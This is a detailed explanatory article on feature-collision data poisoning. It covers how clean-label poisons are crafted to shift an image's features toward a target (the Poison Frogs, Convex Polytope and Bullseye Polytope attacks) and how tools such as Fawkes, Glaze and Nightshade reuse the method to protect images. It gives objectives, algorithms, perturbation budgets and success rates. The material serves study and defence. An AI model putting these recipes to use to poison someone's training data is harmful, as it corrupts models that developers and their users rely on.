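# Feature collision: moving an image's latent features toward a target, as a poisoning attack and as data protection

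## What a feature collision is and who uses one

A feature collision is an image altered so slightly that it still looks like the original to a person, but a neural network represents it almost exactly as it represents another, chosen image. For instance, an altered photograph of a frog still shows a frog, but the numbers the network computes from it are close to those it computes from a particular photograph of an aeroplane. The alteration affects a model when the frog photograph is in its training set, because the model can learn the wrong association between image content and labels.

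Researchers first used feature collision to attack image classifiers through their training data. Later tools used the same computation to protect photographs and artworks. People run these tools on their own images before publishing them, so that a model trained on the images without permission misrepresents the person or the style. The attacks and the protections use mostly the same methods, so evidence about one is often relevant to the other.

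### Features and the distance between them

In a neural network that classifies images, most of the layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called the image's features (or latent representation), and a short final stage turns those numbers into an answer such as "dog". The layers that produce the features are called the feature extractor, written Φ, and Φ(x) is the feature vector of the image x. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced feature collisions as a poisoning method in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They take the features from the last layer before the output, which in InceptionV3, a widely reused image network, gives 2,048 numbers per image.

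The final stage receives only the features, not the pixels. Where it is linear, it computes a score w·Φ(x) + b for each class, and two images' scores for a class can differ by at most the length of w times the distance between their feature vectors. Two images with nearly the same features therefore get nearly the same scores, whatever they show. Because a single flat boundary has to separate dogs from fish, training leads the earlier layers to place dogs on the same side as other dogs, even when the photographs have almost no pixel values in common. Distance between features is therefore a fair guide to what a model treats as similar, unlike distance between pixels.

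It is only a fair guide, though. Training arranges ordinary photographs sensibly, but it does little to make the extractor do the same for images computed to exploit its flaws.

### Training on scraped images

Developers of large image models need far more pictures than they could commission, so they use programs that download images and the accompanying text from public web pages. LAION, a dataset used to train several image generators, holds 5 billion images from 3 billion pages. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the collectors of such datasets usually remove little except images with very short or ill-fitting captions, and leave copyrighted work in. Websites can ask scrapers to stay away, but the request doesn't block them. Cara, a platform for artists with 1.5 million registered users, carries "NoAI" tags, yet scrapers took images from it three times in August 2026.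 The first scrape collected more than 12 million images, according to *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026).

Scraping also lets outsiders add images to the training set. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes how an attacker can place doctored images on the web and wait for a bot to collect them. The attacker controls the pixels of these images and usually little else, and an artist who uploads a painting is in much the same position.

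A collision's effect depends on how the developer trains the model. Training from scratch starts with random weights and fits every layer to the collected images. This is expensive. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) puts training the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion at 150,000 hours of processor time, or about 600,000 dollars. Transfer learning is cheaper because the developer takes a feature extractor that someone else trained, often keeps it frozen, and trains only a new final layer on top. A developer can also start from trained weights and let all the layers change, which many papers call end-to-end training. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), a later attack paper, reserves "from scratch" for training that starts from random weights, which is a useful distinction. A collision computed on a frozen extractor lasts throughout training, but if the extractor changes,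 the two images' features may drift apart.

### Terms for poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary inserts or modifies part of the training data to change what a model learns. Its taxonomy separates attacks that degrade a model's overall performance from targeted attacks, which change its answer on a few chosen inputs. Feature collision began as a targeted attack.

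It is also a clean-label method, which means that every poison (perturbed training image) carries the label an honest person would give it. To make a classifier call an aeroplane a frog, a clean-label attack adds perturbed pictures of frogs labelled "frog". The older, cruder method adds the aeroplane itself under the label "frog", which anyone who checks the labels will catch.

The base image is the clean picture the attacker starts from. The target is the image whose features the poison is meant to acquire; in protective tools it can also be an identity, a style or a concept. The perturbation budget limits how far the poison can differ from the base, often as a cap ε on the change to any pixel value. A common cap is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, which is about 3% of the range from black to white.

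Someone computing a perturbation needs a feature extractor. In the white-box case, they know the model that will later train on the image and can use its extractor. In the black-box case, they don't know the model, so they must use a surrogate and hope that the collision transfers. Knowledge of the extractor matters most for feature collisions, but sources differ on whether a white-box attacker must also know the training data. Shafahi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the network and its weights but has not seen the training data. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) calls this white-box, while NIST would call it "gray-box" because its white-box attacker also knows the training data.

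### The shared objective

The person making a collision looks for a small change δ to the base image x that brings the features of the changed image as close as possible to those of the target T. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of ways to keep knowledge out of models, give an objective that for a single image comes to:

minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(T)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

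Dist is the distance between two feature vectors, usually Euclidean distance or its square, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change to the image. Papers differ mostly in how they measure that size. In their main experiments, Shafahi and colleagues set no cap but added a penalty that grows with the distance from the base image. In a variant, they capped the change at 2 steps out of 255. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) allowed up to 16 steps in most experiments. Makers of protective tools tend to prefer perceptual measures, which estimate how different two images look to a person, because a change of 8 steps is easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel.

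It may seem odd that so small a change can move an image's features at all. The reason is that an image has very many pixel values and the perturbation can use all of them at once. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1, and a single linear feature that multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Now change every value by 8/255, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change contributes 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, and all of them push the same way:

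3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. What remains grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The two perturbations are equally large at every pixel, but the aligned one moves the feature about 55 times as far. How large a shift of 0.96 is depends on how much the feature varies between ordinary images. If pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the feature would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the aligned perturbation would move it about seven standard deviations. The ratio between aligned and random shifts grows with image size, rising from 55 to 388 for a 224 by 224 image, a common input size with 150,528 values.

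The example makes the method look more effective than it is, for two reasons. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble one another, so real features can vary more than this calculation allows. A collision also has to match a whole vector, perhaps 2,048 numbers, within one perturbation budget, and a change that helps one feature may hurt another. Deep features are not linear either, although they often behave roughly linearly over small changes. The calculation still shows why ordinary noise of the same strength, such as the grain of a camera sensor, generally does not produce a collision, because the signs of the noise are unrelated to the weights.

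### What the poisoner wants and what the protector wants

The idea of steering features predates its use in poisoning. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes how Sabour and colleagues perturbed an image by a limited amount until its hidden-layer features resembled those of a target image from another class. Their aim was to fool an already trained model with the altered image itself.

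In 2018 Shafahi and colleagues put such images into the training set instead. The poisoner perturbs images of one class, say frogs, so that their features lie close to those of one particular aeroplane image, which stays unaltered. If the attack works, a model that learns to label that region of feature space "frog" will also label the aeroplane a frog. This suits an attacker who cannot alter the input when the model is used, such as a person who walks past a staffed checkpoint with a face recognition camera. *Bullseye Polytope* calls it the first clean-label poisoning attack, which is slightly overstated, since Shafahi and colleagues themselves point to a similar attack that Koh and Liang demonstrated by another method in 2017.

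Two years later, *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) used the same computation to protect faces. Users perturb their own photographs toward the features of a different person before posting them. This protective perturbation is called a cloak. If a company scrapes the photographs and trains a recognition model on them, the model learns to associate the user's name with the wrong features. A clean picture of the user, from a street camera for example, then has features far from those associated with the user's name, so the model identifies the user as someone else.

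The poisoner wants the model to make errors on the target, while the protector wants it to make errors on clean images of the person or style in the perturbed ones. The protector uses the target mainly as a direction in which to move the features, so the person whose features a Fawkes user borrows need not appear in the tracker's model. The protector's job is harder in one respect, because an attacker can succeed with one wrong answer about one preselected image, whereas a cloak has to work for every photograph that anyone may take of the user in future.

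Text-to-image models have no class labels, but captions play the same role. In the simplified account that Shan, Cryan and colleagues give in the Glaze paper, the generator predicts a feature vector from a caption, and training adjusts the generator until the prediction matches Φ(x), the features of the captioned image. When someone uses the model, the generator predicts features from their prompt, and a decoder turns them into a picture. If a training image has the features of something else, the model learns to associate the caption's words with that other thing. Glaze (2023) uses this to protect an artist's style from people who adapt a model to a small set of the artist's works. Nightshade, which its makers described in 2023 and which Zhang and colleagues date to 2024, targets the general model and the meaning of a word such as "dog". It belongs to both traditions, since its makers call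 it a poisoning attack and propose it to content owners as a deterrent against scrapers who ignore opt-outs.

By 2026 the method was well established in the literature. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 187 works, group Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade under feature collision and trace all three to the 2018 attack. Artists can still download Glaze 2.2 from the project's website, which also links to Nightshade. Research on attacks has also continued and extended beyond images. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) uses feature collisions against speech classifiers.

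### Opposite meanings of "target class"

Different papers use the word "target" for different sides of the collision. Part of the confusion comes from backdoor attacks, in which the attacker teaches a model to misclassify any input that carries a certain mark, called the trigger. In papers on these attacks, the "target" is usually the class the attacker wants the model to output, and in a clean-label attack the perturbed images belong to that class.

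| Work | What the attacker or protector perturbs | What the features move toward |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | images of the "base class" | an image of the "target class" |
| Zhu and colleagues | images of the "targeted class" | the "target" image, from another class |
| Saha and colleagues | images of the "target category" | "source" images with a trigger pasted on |
| *DRL-CLBA* | recordings of the "target class" | "source-class" recordings with a trigger |
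| Shan and colleagues (Fawkes) | the user's own photographs | photographs of a "target" person |
| Shan and colleagues (Nightshade) | images of the "targeted concept" | images of the "destination concept" |

By the earlier definition, the target is always the entry in the right-hand column. Zhu and colleagues use the word both ways in one sentence, choosing a base image from the "targeted class" and moving it toward the "target". It is safer to tell the base from the target by the formula than by the name. The perturbed image has to resemble the base in its pixels and the target only in its features.

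## Crafting one collision and what it does in training

Making a collision means trading visible change against a closer match in features. Shafahi and colleagues combined the two in one quantity and searched for the image x that makes it as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

In their notation, f is the feature extractor Φ, t is the target and b is the base image. The feature term on the left measures how far the features of x are from the target's, and the pixel term on the right measures how far x has moved from the base. The attacker chooses the pixel term's weight, β. A larger β keeps the image closer to the base but makes the feature match worse. Goldblum and colleagues explain that the pixel term promotes the clean-label property, because people will label a poison "frog" only if it still looks like the original frog.

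In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on InceptionV3 with all but the last layer frozen, and on a scaled-down version of AlexNet, a 2012 design, with every layer trainable. Both image classifiers are small or old by current standards, so the success rates below describe what worked on those networks at the time.

### The algorithm

The search starts from the base image and repeats two steps:

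forward: x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖²

backward: x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

The forward step uses only the feature term. The gradient ∇ of this term measures how fast the distance to the target's features grows as each pixel value increases. The step moves the image a short way in the opposite direction, and the step size λ sets how far. Training a network uses the same kind of computation, except that here the pixels change and the weights stay fixed.

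The backward step deals only with the pixel term. It moves the image x̂ part of the way back to the base b by taking a weighted average of the two. If λβ is 0.1, the average is ten parts x̂ to one part b.

This procedure is an instance of forward-backward splitting, a way to minimise a sum of two functions that *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting with a FASTA Implementation* (Goldstein, Studer and Baraniuk, 2014) describes. When both functions are convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), it converges as long as the step size is small enough. A deep network's feature term isn't convex, so the attacker isn't guaranteed to find the best collision and runs the loop until the match is close enough. Shafahi and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 rounds on InceptionV3 and used 12,000 on the small AlexNet.

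The backward step above, as printed in the paper, does not quite fit the paper's objective. By Goldstein and colleagues' definition, a pixel term of β‖x − b‖² calls for 2λβ in both places where the formula has λβ. The printed version therefore converges to the solution for β/2, with a somewhat closer match and a somewhat larger change to the image. This matters little to an attacker who tunes β by eye, but it matters when reproducing a result from a stated β.

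### What β does in a simple case

The linear feature from the previous section, with its 3,072 pixel values and weights of +0.01 or −0.01, shows the trade-off in numbers. Suppose the target's feature is higher than the base's by exactly 1. The best perturbation changes every value by the same amount a, upwards or downwards to match the sign of the weight. This raises the feature by 3,072 × 0.01 × a = 30.72a, and the squared distance from the base is 3,072a². The quantity to minimise is then:

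(1 − 30.72a)² + β × 3,072a²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the change per pixel value and the part of the gap that remains:

a = 0.01 / (β + 0.3072)

remaining gap = β / (β + 0.3072)

| β | Gap that remains | Change to each pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | about 2/255 |
| 0.1 | 25% | about 6/255 |
| 0.01 | 3% | about 8/255 |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 removes most of the remaining gap and adds only 2 steps of pixel change. Lowering it further gains almost nothing, since a pixel change of 8.3/255 closes the gap completely.

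The loop converges quickly. With β = 0.1, a step size of 1 and the corrected backward step, the first forward step moves each pixel value by about 5/255, and the backward step moves it back by a little under 1/255. The remaining gap is 49% of the original after the first round and 32% after the second, and it settles at 25%.

The 0.3072 in both formulas is the squared length of the weight vector, so whether a given β is large or small depends on how strongly the features respond to the pixels. It also depends on units, because the same trade-off needs a β 65,025 times smaller if pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. For this reason, Shafahi and colleagues rescaled β on InceptionV3 according to the size of each base image, and a β from one paper means little in another.

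### A cap on each pixel

The pixel term penalizes change but doesn't limit it, so the algorithm will make a large change if that improves the match enough. In their capped variant, Shafahi and colleagues dropped the pixel term, took gradient steps on the feature term alone, and after each step clipped every pixel to within ε of its value in the base image. Clipping replaces an image outside this limit with the nearest one allowed. Goldstein and colleagues treat this kind of projection as a special case of the backward step.

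In the linear example, the cap of 2/255 would leave 76% of the gap, but on InceptionV3 the attack worked as often with the cap as without it. Image size probably explains part of the difference. An InceptionV3 input of 299 by 299 pixels has 87 times as many values as the image in the example, and small changes to all of them can add up.

### When the extractor is frozen

Suppose the poison is a picture of a dog whose features are close to those of the target, a particular picture of a fish. The developer adds the poison to the training set under the label "dog" and trains only the final layer. Because the extractor is frozen, the poison's features stay close to the target's during training. A boundary fitted to clean data would leave both on the fish side. Training penalises the error on the poison, so the boundary turns until the poison is on the dog side.

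The target then usually ends up on the dog side too. Its features are so close to the poison's that the two get nearly the same scores, so if the poison is far enough onto the dog side, the model also classifies the target as a dog. Because the target is not in the training set, its correct label has no effect on the boundary.

To test this, Shafahi and colleagues took 900 dog and 900 fish photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, as clean training data. In each of 1,099 trials, they targeted a different test photograph (698 dogs and 401 fish in total) and added one poison to the training set. They optimised each poison until its features were within 3 units of the target's, the smallest distance between any two training images, or until they reached the limit on rounds. Then they trained the final layer from random weights.

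The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, so most targets were far from the decision boundary. Test accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2% and at most 0.4%, which a developer would be unlikely to notice. The capped variant also succeeded every time.

Shafahi and colleagues also measured how far the boundary turned, using the angle between the final layer's weights with and without the poison. It turned 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data. One of the paper's conference reviewers asked what such an angle means in a space with thousands of dimensions. It would be easier to interpret alongside the angle between two clean runs, since runs that start from different random weights can also end with different weights. The stronger evidence for rotation is that the extractor was frozen, so only the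 boundary could have changed.

### Why the dog and fish test was easy

The final layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples to fit. A linear classifier with more weights than examples, and no duplicate examples, can nearly always fit every label, including the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues note this and warn that 100% success is not generally possible in transfer learning.

Linear algebra shows why accuracy on other images hardly fell. The features of the 1,800 clean images span at most 1,800 of the 2,048 dimensions. That leaves at least 248 dimensions in which the weights can change without altering the score of any clean training image. If a poison's features extend into those dimensions, such a change can shift the boundary so that the poison falls on the other side, along with the target if the two are close enough there. Actual training also changes the weights in other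 dimensions, but fitting the poison doesn't require a worse fit on the clean images.

The advantage remained when Shafahi and colleagues added 900 cat photographs as a third class, and they succeeded on all 100 targets they tried. Each class has its own set of weights, so the final layer then had 6,144 weights for about 2,700 examples. The attack is harder against a final layer on ResNet-18, a newer network with 512 features, trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset of 50,000 images in ten classes. That layer has only about 5,000 weights, and in *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) measured success in only 15 to 35% of trials, even with 500 poisons in each.

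Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% success rate with the 57% that Koh and Liang (2017) reached on the same task with the same network in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The comparison favors the newer method because Koh and Liang altered one existing training image, and only by amounts too small to change its stored 8-bit pixel values, whereas Shafahi and colleagues added a new image and allowed larger changes to it, even under their cap of 2/255. With two altered images, Koh and Liang changed the answer on 77% of the test images, and with ten they changed it on all but one of 591. The older attack was already strong on this task, which is further evidence that the task was easy.

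Frozen feature extractors are still common, so the mechanism is relevant beyond the 2018 test. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applies feature collision to reward models, which score generated pictures so that a text-to-image model can learn what people prefer. Many reward models use features from a frozen public encoder such as CLIP. An attacker with the same encoder can make a harmless-looking picture that has the features of a malicious concept, and the reward model then learns to give that concept a high score.

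### When every layer can change

The second experiment used CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. Shafahi and colleagues first trained the small AlexNet on clean data for 200 passes, reaching 74.5% test accuracy. They then added the poisons and trained all the layers for another 10 passes at a very low learning rate. They call this end-to-end training, but it started from trained weights and reused the same clean data. A network that starts from random weights has no trained feature extractor with which to compute a collision. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) tested feature-collision poisons in that setting in *MetaPoison*, and none succeeded.

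With a single poison, a frog image given the features of an aeroplane, the attack failed even though the network started from trained weights. The poison and the target overlapped in the clean network's feature space, but after retraining the poison was back among the frogs, the target was still among the aeroplanes, and the decision boundary had barely moved.

Shafahi and colleagues trace this to a flaw in the early layers, which respond strongly to a pattern of small pixel changes that has nothing to do with aeroplanes. That response places the poison next to the aeroplane. Retraining on the poison with the label "frog" then produces a large error, which a frozen network can reduce only by turning the boundary. If all the layers are free, training can correct the flaw instead, so that the network represents the picture as the frog it shows. Developers use the same effect deliberately in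 adversarial training, where they train a network on perturbed images with correct labels to make it more robust.

The plots support most of this account. The poison's features moved while the boundary stayed in place, so something before the final layer must have changed. But the plots show only the features just before that layer, so they don't establish that the correction took place in the early layers.

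It is also hard to tell how much of the contrast with the dog and fish test comes from freezing, because the two experiments differ in the network, the images, the number of classes and the size of the training set. A reviewer of Shafahi and colleagues asked for a comparison of frozen and unfrozen training on the same data, and still found their claims about the difference too speculative after reading their reply. Whatever that comparison would show, a collision holds only for a particular extractor, so later training can undo an attack that has already worked. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), the effect of the poisons gradually wears off if the developer retrains the whole model on new clean data.

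### Many bases and a faint copy of the target

To make the attack work with all layers free, Shafahi and colleagues used many poisons, made each from a different base image, and blended a faint copy of the target into every base before optimising it:

b ← γt + (1 − γ)b

They call the copy a watermark. The opacity γ was usually 30%, so each pixel of the new base was 30% target and 70% original.

The overlay puts a faint outline of the aeroplane in the poison, so the poison and the target share a real visual feature, not one produced by a flaw in the network. Training can't easily make the network insensitive to that outline without making the network worse at recognising aeroplanes. The variety of bases matters because a network can learn to recognise one particular frog under any perturbation, but 50 different frogs share little except their class and the traces of the target. Training then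 tends to move all the poisons toward the frogs, and the target moves with them. The boundary again stayed almost still, whereas in the frozen case only the boundary could move.

With 50 poisons (0.1% of the training set), the attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the targets were birds and the poisons were dogs. Success rose as the number of poisons increased from 1 to 70, and fell when the overlay was reduced to 20%. For aeroplane targets and frog poisons, the rate was 53%. Each setting had 30 trials, so the 60% rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

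An attacker who can choose the target can succeed more often. Shafahi and colleagues picked the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network classified correctly with the least confidence, and succeeded on 70% of them. Such outliers lie far from most of their class and often close to the boundary, so they are easier to push across it. The success rate was 17 points higher than for random aeroplanes, which is suggestive at best with so few trials, but newer work supports it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how consistently clean models classified each test image over many training runs. Feature collision on a frozen ResNet-18 succeeded much less often on images that were classified consistently than on those that were not. A model's confidence at the end of training may not show this difference. In a test with a different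 attack, the finished model was almost certain about both groups of images, yet the attack succeeded on 91% of attempts against the less consistently classified group and 47% against the more consistently classified one.

All three ingredients seem to be necessary. In a comparison using one target aeroplane, Shafahi and colleagues found that the attack failed when they made all 50 poisons from the same frog, when they left out the overlay, and when they kept the overlay but skipped the optimisation. One target is weak evidence, but Huang and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the original, also report that the attack fails without the overlay.

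StingRay, an earlier attack described in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018), also altered correctly labelled examples to resemble a target, but it poisoned an image network without any overlay. Shafahi and colleagues object that StingRay's poisons had to fill at least 12.5% of every batch of training images, far more than an outsider could arrange. The overlay may therefore be necessary only when poisons are rare.

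### Whether the overlay is still clean-label

An honest person would probably give most of the overlaid images the labels they already carry. For example, a picture of a dog with a faint bird over it still shows a dog, and the bird is easy to miss at 32 by 32 pixels. Shafahi and colleagues say that an overlay at 30% opacity is often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10 images, while one at 50% is noticeable. They also concede that the frog images overlaid with aeroplanes don't always look clean.

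The overlay is much harder to describe as a small perturbation. If a pixel value differs by 100 steps out of 255 between the target and the base, a 30% overlay changes the base pixel by 30 steps, almost four times the common cap of 8. The largest possible change is 76 steps. On a photograph of ordinary size, the result would probably look like a double exposure. The 60% and 70% success rates are therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve with invisible changes.

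Even without an overlay, the pixel term does not ensure that a poison looks natural. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) point out that the term sets no limit on how much the image changes, and they show a cat image that the method made unrecognisable. They conclude that some attacks described as clean-label are not, and they cap the change at 8/255 when they compare methods.

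A person checking labels could still miss the poisons. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisons that alter features but keep a correct label. Shafahi and colleagues expect their own images to go unnoticed by an inspector who does not know the target or see the poisons side by side. An inspector who saw all 50 together would have a better chance, because the same faint aeroplane is in every image.

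## Using several poisons against an unknown model

Shafahi and colleagues computed every collision on the network they later trained. If the attacker has only a surrogate network, the collision often fails on the developer's network. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues addressed this by making several poisons surround the target in feature space, so that no single poison has to match it. Other attacks use groups of poisons to target several views of one object, or any image that carries a certain mark.

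### Why a collision often fails on another extractor

Two networks can classify the same photographs equally well but compute different features, because training only requires each network's final layer to separate that network's own features. In the linear example from the earlier sections, every pixel change follows the sign of a weight in one network. Suppose a second network's weights have the same sign for only 60% of the pixel values. Most of the contributions then cancel, and the feature moves by 0.19 instead of 0.96. If only half of the signs agree, the feature doesn't move.

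Networks trained on similar data do share some weaknesses, so one perturbation can work on several of them. An obvious approach is therefore to make each poison collide with the target on many surrogates at once. Zhu and colleagues write this as a loss to minimise:

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖Φᵢ(xⱼ) − Φᵢ(T)‖² / ‖Φᵢ(T)‖²

Here Φᵢ is the i-th surrogate extractor and xⱼ is the j-th poison. Dividing by the squared length of the target's feature vector puts the extractors on the same scale. Without this division, an extractor whose features are ten times as large would count a hundred times as much.

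With 18 surrogates of 512 features each, this loss requires a poison to match 9,216 feature values, but a 32 by 32 colour image has only 3,072 pixel values to adjust. As a result, the search tends to draw the target into the poison, probably because the target's own shapes are the surest way to produce its features in every network. When Zhu and colleagues moved photographs of hooks toward a photograph of a fish, one poison came to contain the fish's tail and another almost the whole fish. Shafahi and colleagues added a faint copy of the target on purpose, but here the search itself produces the copy, which an inspector may notice.

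### How a group of poisons captures the target

The poisons don't have to be close to the target if they lie on opposite sides of it. Take a space with only two features and put the target at (0, 0):

| Poisons | Distance of each from the target | Sum of squared distances | Can a straight line separate them from the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) | 0.14 | 0.04 | yes |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1.41 | 4 | no |

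The vertical line at 0.05 has both near poisons on its right and the target on its left, so a classifier can fit the poisons and still classify the target correctly. The far poisons are ten times as distant, which makes their collision loss a hundred times higher, but no line can put both of them on one side and the target on the other. A linear classifier gives them the scores w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b. These average to b, the target's score, so if both poisons score above zero, the target does too.

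Zhu and colleagues prove that every linear classifier that gives all the poisons the same label also gives the target that label if and only if the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. These averages form a convex polytope, which is a line segment for two poisons and a triangle for three.

One half of the proof generalises the calculation above. A classifier chooses the poisons' label over another label when the score for the poisons' label minus the score for the other is positive. If the target is a weighted average of the poisons, its score difference is the same weighted average of theirs. When all the poisons' differences are positive, the target's is too, so it gets the poisons' label.

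For the other half, suppose the target lies outside the polytope, and let u be the point of the polytope nearest to it. The boundary halfway between the target and u, perpendicular to the line joining them, separates the target from every poison. If a poison lay on the target's side, a small step from u toward that poison would stay inside the polytope and come closer to the target, which is impossible because u is already the nearest point. In the example with the near poisons, u is (0.1, 0) and the boundary is the vertical line at 0.05. The printed proof contains a small error at this step. It states that the derivative of the distance to the target is zero at u, but it can also be positive, since a step away from u may increase the distance. The conclusion still holds because it needs only a derivative of at least zero.

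### The convex polytope attack

To find such poisons, Zhu and colleagues minimise the distance between the target and a weighted average of the poisons, summed over the surrogates:

½ Σᵢ ‖Φᵢ(T) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ Φᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖Φᵢ(T)‖²

The weights cᵢⱼ can differ between surrogates, so the target may lie in a different part of each surrogate's polytope. Each iteration of the search finds the best weights for the current poisons, takes one gradient step on the poisons, and clips them to the cap ε. Dropout switches off a random part of each surrogate at every step, which makes each surrogate behave like many slightly different networks.

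The new loss is much easier to satisfy. With the 18 surrogates above, colliding all five poisons with the target means matching 46,080 numbers, but the poisons have only 15,360 pixel values between them. Under the new loss, their weighted average has to match only 9,216 numbers. Poisons made this way show almost no trace of the target.

The guarantee holds only if the developer's model gives the poisons their own label and the target lies inside the polytope in the developer's feature space, which the attacker can't check. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, so in a space of 512 features, the target will almost always lie somewhat outside their polytope on an unknown network. In practice, the attack needs the target only to be close to the polytope. This is still easier to achieve than a collision, because the target can be near any point between the poisons instead of having to be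 near one of them.

Zhu and colleagues tested both losses on CIFAR-10. They trained the extractors on 48,000 images, froze them, and fitted a new final layer to 500 other images, including five poisoned photographs of ships. They attacked 50 target photographs of frogs, one at a time. The 18 surrogates came from six network designs. The victims, meaning the networks under attack, were new copies of those six designs with different weights, plus two designs not used for the surrogates. The ensemble collision succeeded on at most half of the targets for every victim, while the polytope attack succeeded on about half or more for most victims.

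These conditions favoured the attacker. The victims' extractors were trained on the same images as the surrogates, and Zhu and colleagues chose the training settings so that the final layer would fit all 500 images, including the poisons. The cap of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 allows changes of about 25 steps out of 255, about three times the common cap of 8.

When the victim retrained all its layers, surrounding the target with a polytope of poisons in only the last layer's features almost never worked. Zhu and colleagues then optimised the poisons to surround the target at several depths at once, and the success rate rose above 60% on designs also used as surrogates. GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the surrogates', remained very hard to attack.

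### Putting the target in the centre

The polytope loss reaches zero as soon as the target is just inside the polytope, and nothing then moves it further in. On a slightly different extractor it can easily end up outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) fixes this by giving all k poisons the same weight:

Σᵢ ‖Φᵢ(T) − (1/k) Σⱼ Φᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖Φᵢ(T)‖²

This loss is zero only when the target coincides with the average of the poisons.

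Zhu and colleagues described the ensemble collision as the equal-weights case of their own loss, but an appendix to *Bullseye Polytope* corrects this. On any one extractor, the poisons' average squared distance from the target equals the squared distance between the target and the poisons' mean, plus the poisons' average squared distance from that mean. A collision has to make both terms small, but Bullseye Polytope only has to make the first small, so the poisons can stay spread out. For the far pair in the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 2.

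A further experiment supports the explanation that the improvement comes from centring. The researchers fixed the weights at nine uneven settings, and success generally rose as the weights became more even, especially on unfamiliar model designs. Fixing the weights was therefore not enough by itself. In the original polytope attack, the weights shift towards the poisons nearest the target, until the five poisons contribute about as much as three equal ones would.

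Equal weights also remove the slowest part of the computation. With five poisons and 18 surrogates, the original attack took about 17 hours on a graphics processor, and about 15 of those were spent finding the weights. With ten poisons and 800 steps, *Bullseye Polytope* reports 7 minutes and a 57.75% success rate for the new attack, compared with 603 minutes and 51.25% for the old one. Xu and colleagues, who needed to run thousands of attacks, left out the original method because one run took over an hour on a recent graphics card, compared with 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope and 40 seconds for a plain collision.

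The gain in success depends on the setting. With a frozen extractor and five poisons, the best-tested variants of Bullseye Polytope led by 7 to 8 percentage points. That figure is an average over all 4,000 steps, so it partly reflects faster progress. When the victim retrained all its layers, the lead was 27 points after 1,500 steps, though a slower method might have caught up with more time. Neither attack worked on GoogLeNet in that setting.

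Both attacks depend heavily on the surrogates sharing training images with the victim. When there was no overlap, each attack succeeded only 20 to 25% of the time, and centring the target hardly helped. The choice of classes matters less. Success averaged 41% over all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 47% for frogs classified as ships.

Adding poisons raised the success rate more than allowing larger changes to each one. Success rose from 28% with three poisons to 58% with ten. With five poisons, raising the perturbation cap from 0.03 to 0.1 increased success from 33% to about 43%, and tripling the cap again added almost nothing. According to *Bullseye Polytope*, most failures occurred because clean images of the target's own class lay close to the target in the victim's feature space. The victim then assigned some of the poisons to that class too, which breaks the first condition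 of the guarantee. Extra poisons help because they can outnumber these neighbours, which remain even when the perturbation is larger.

Surrounding the target also helps when the attacker knows the extractor. In tests by Han and colleagues, plain collisions succeeded in 15 to 35% of trials, while Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95 to 100% with the same number of poisons. Against unknown designs, an attacker with only one surrogate succeeds about a tenth of the time or less, so the transfer results above depend heavily on the large set of surrogates. *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, by Guo and Liu, instead uses a single poison and adds terms to the collision loss that push the poison's features away from those of its own base image.

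### Several views of one object

A polytope around the features of one photograph of a car may not contain the features of another photograph of the same car. *Bullseye Polytope* therefore also describes a version that replaces the target's features with the average over several photographs of the object. The researchers tested it on photographs of cars taken every 3 to 4 degrees through a full rotation. They used 14 cars that the networks already recognised reliably, and for each car they made five poisons from photographs of frogs. They then measured how often the victim model classified the car as a frog from angles that the attacker had not used.

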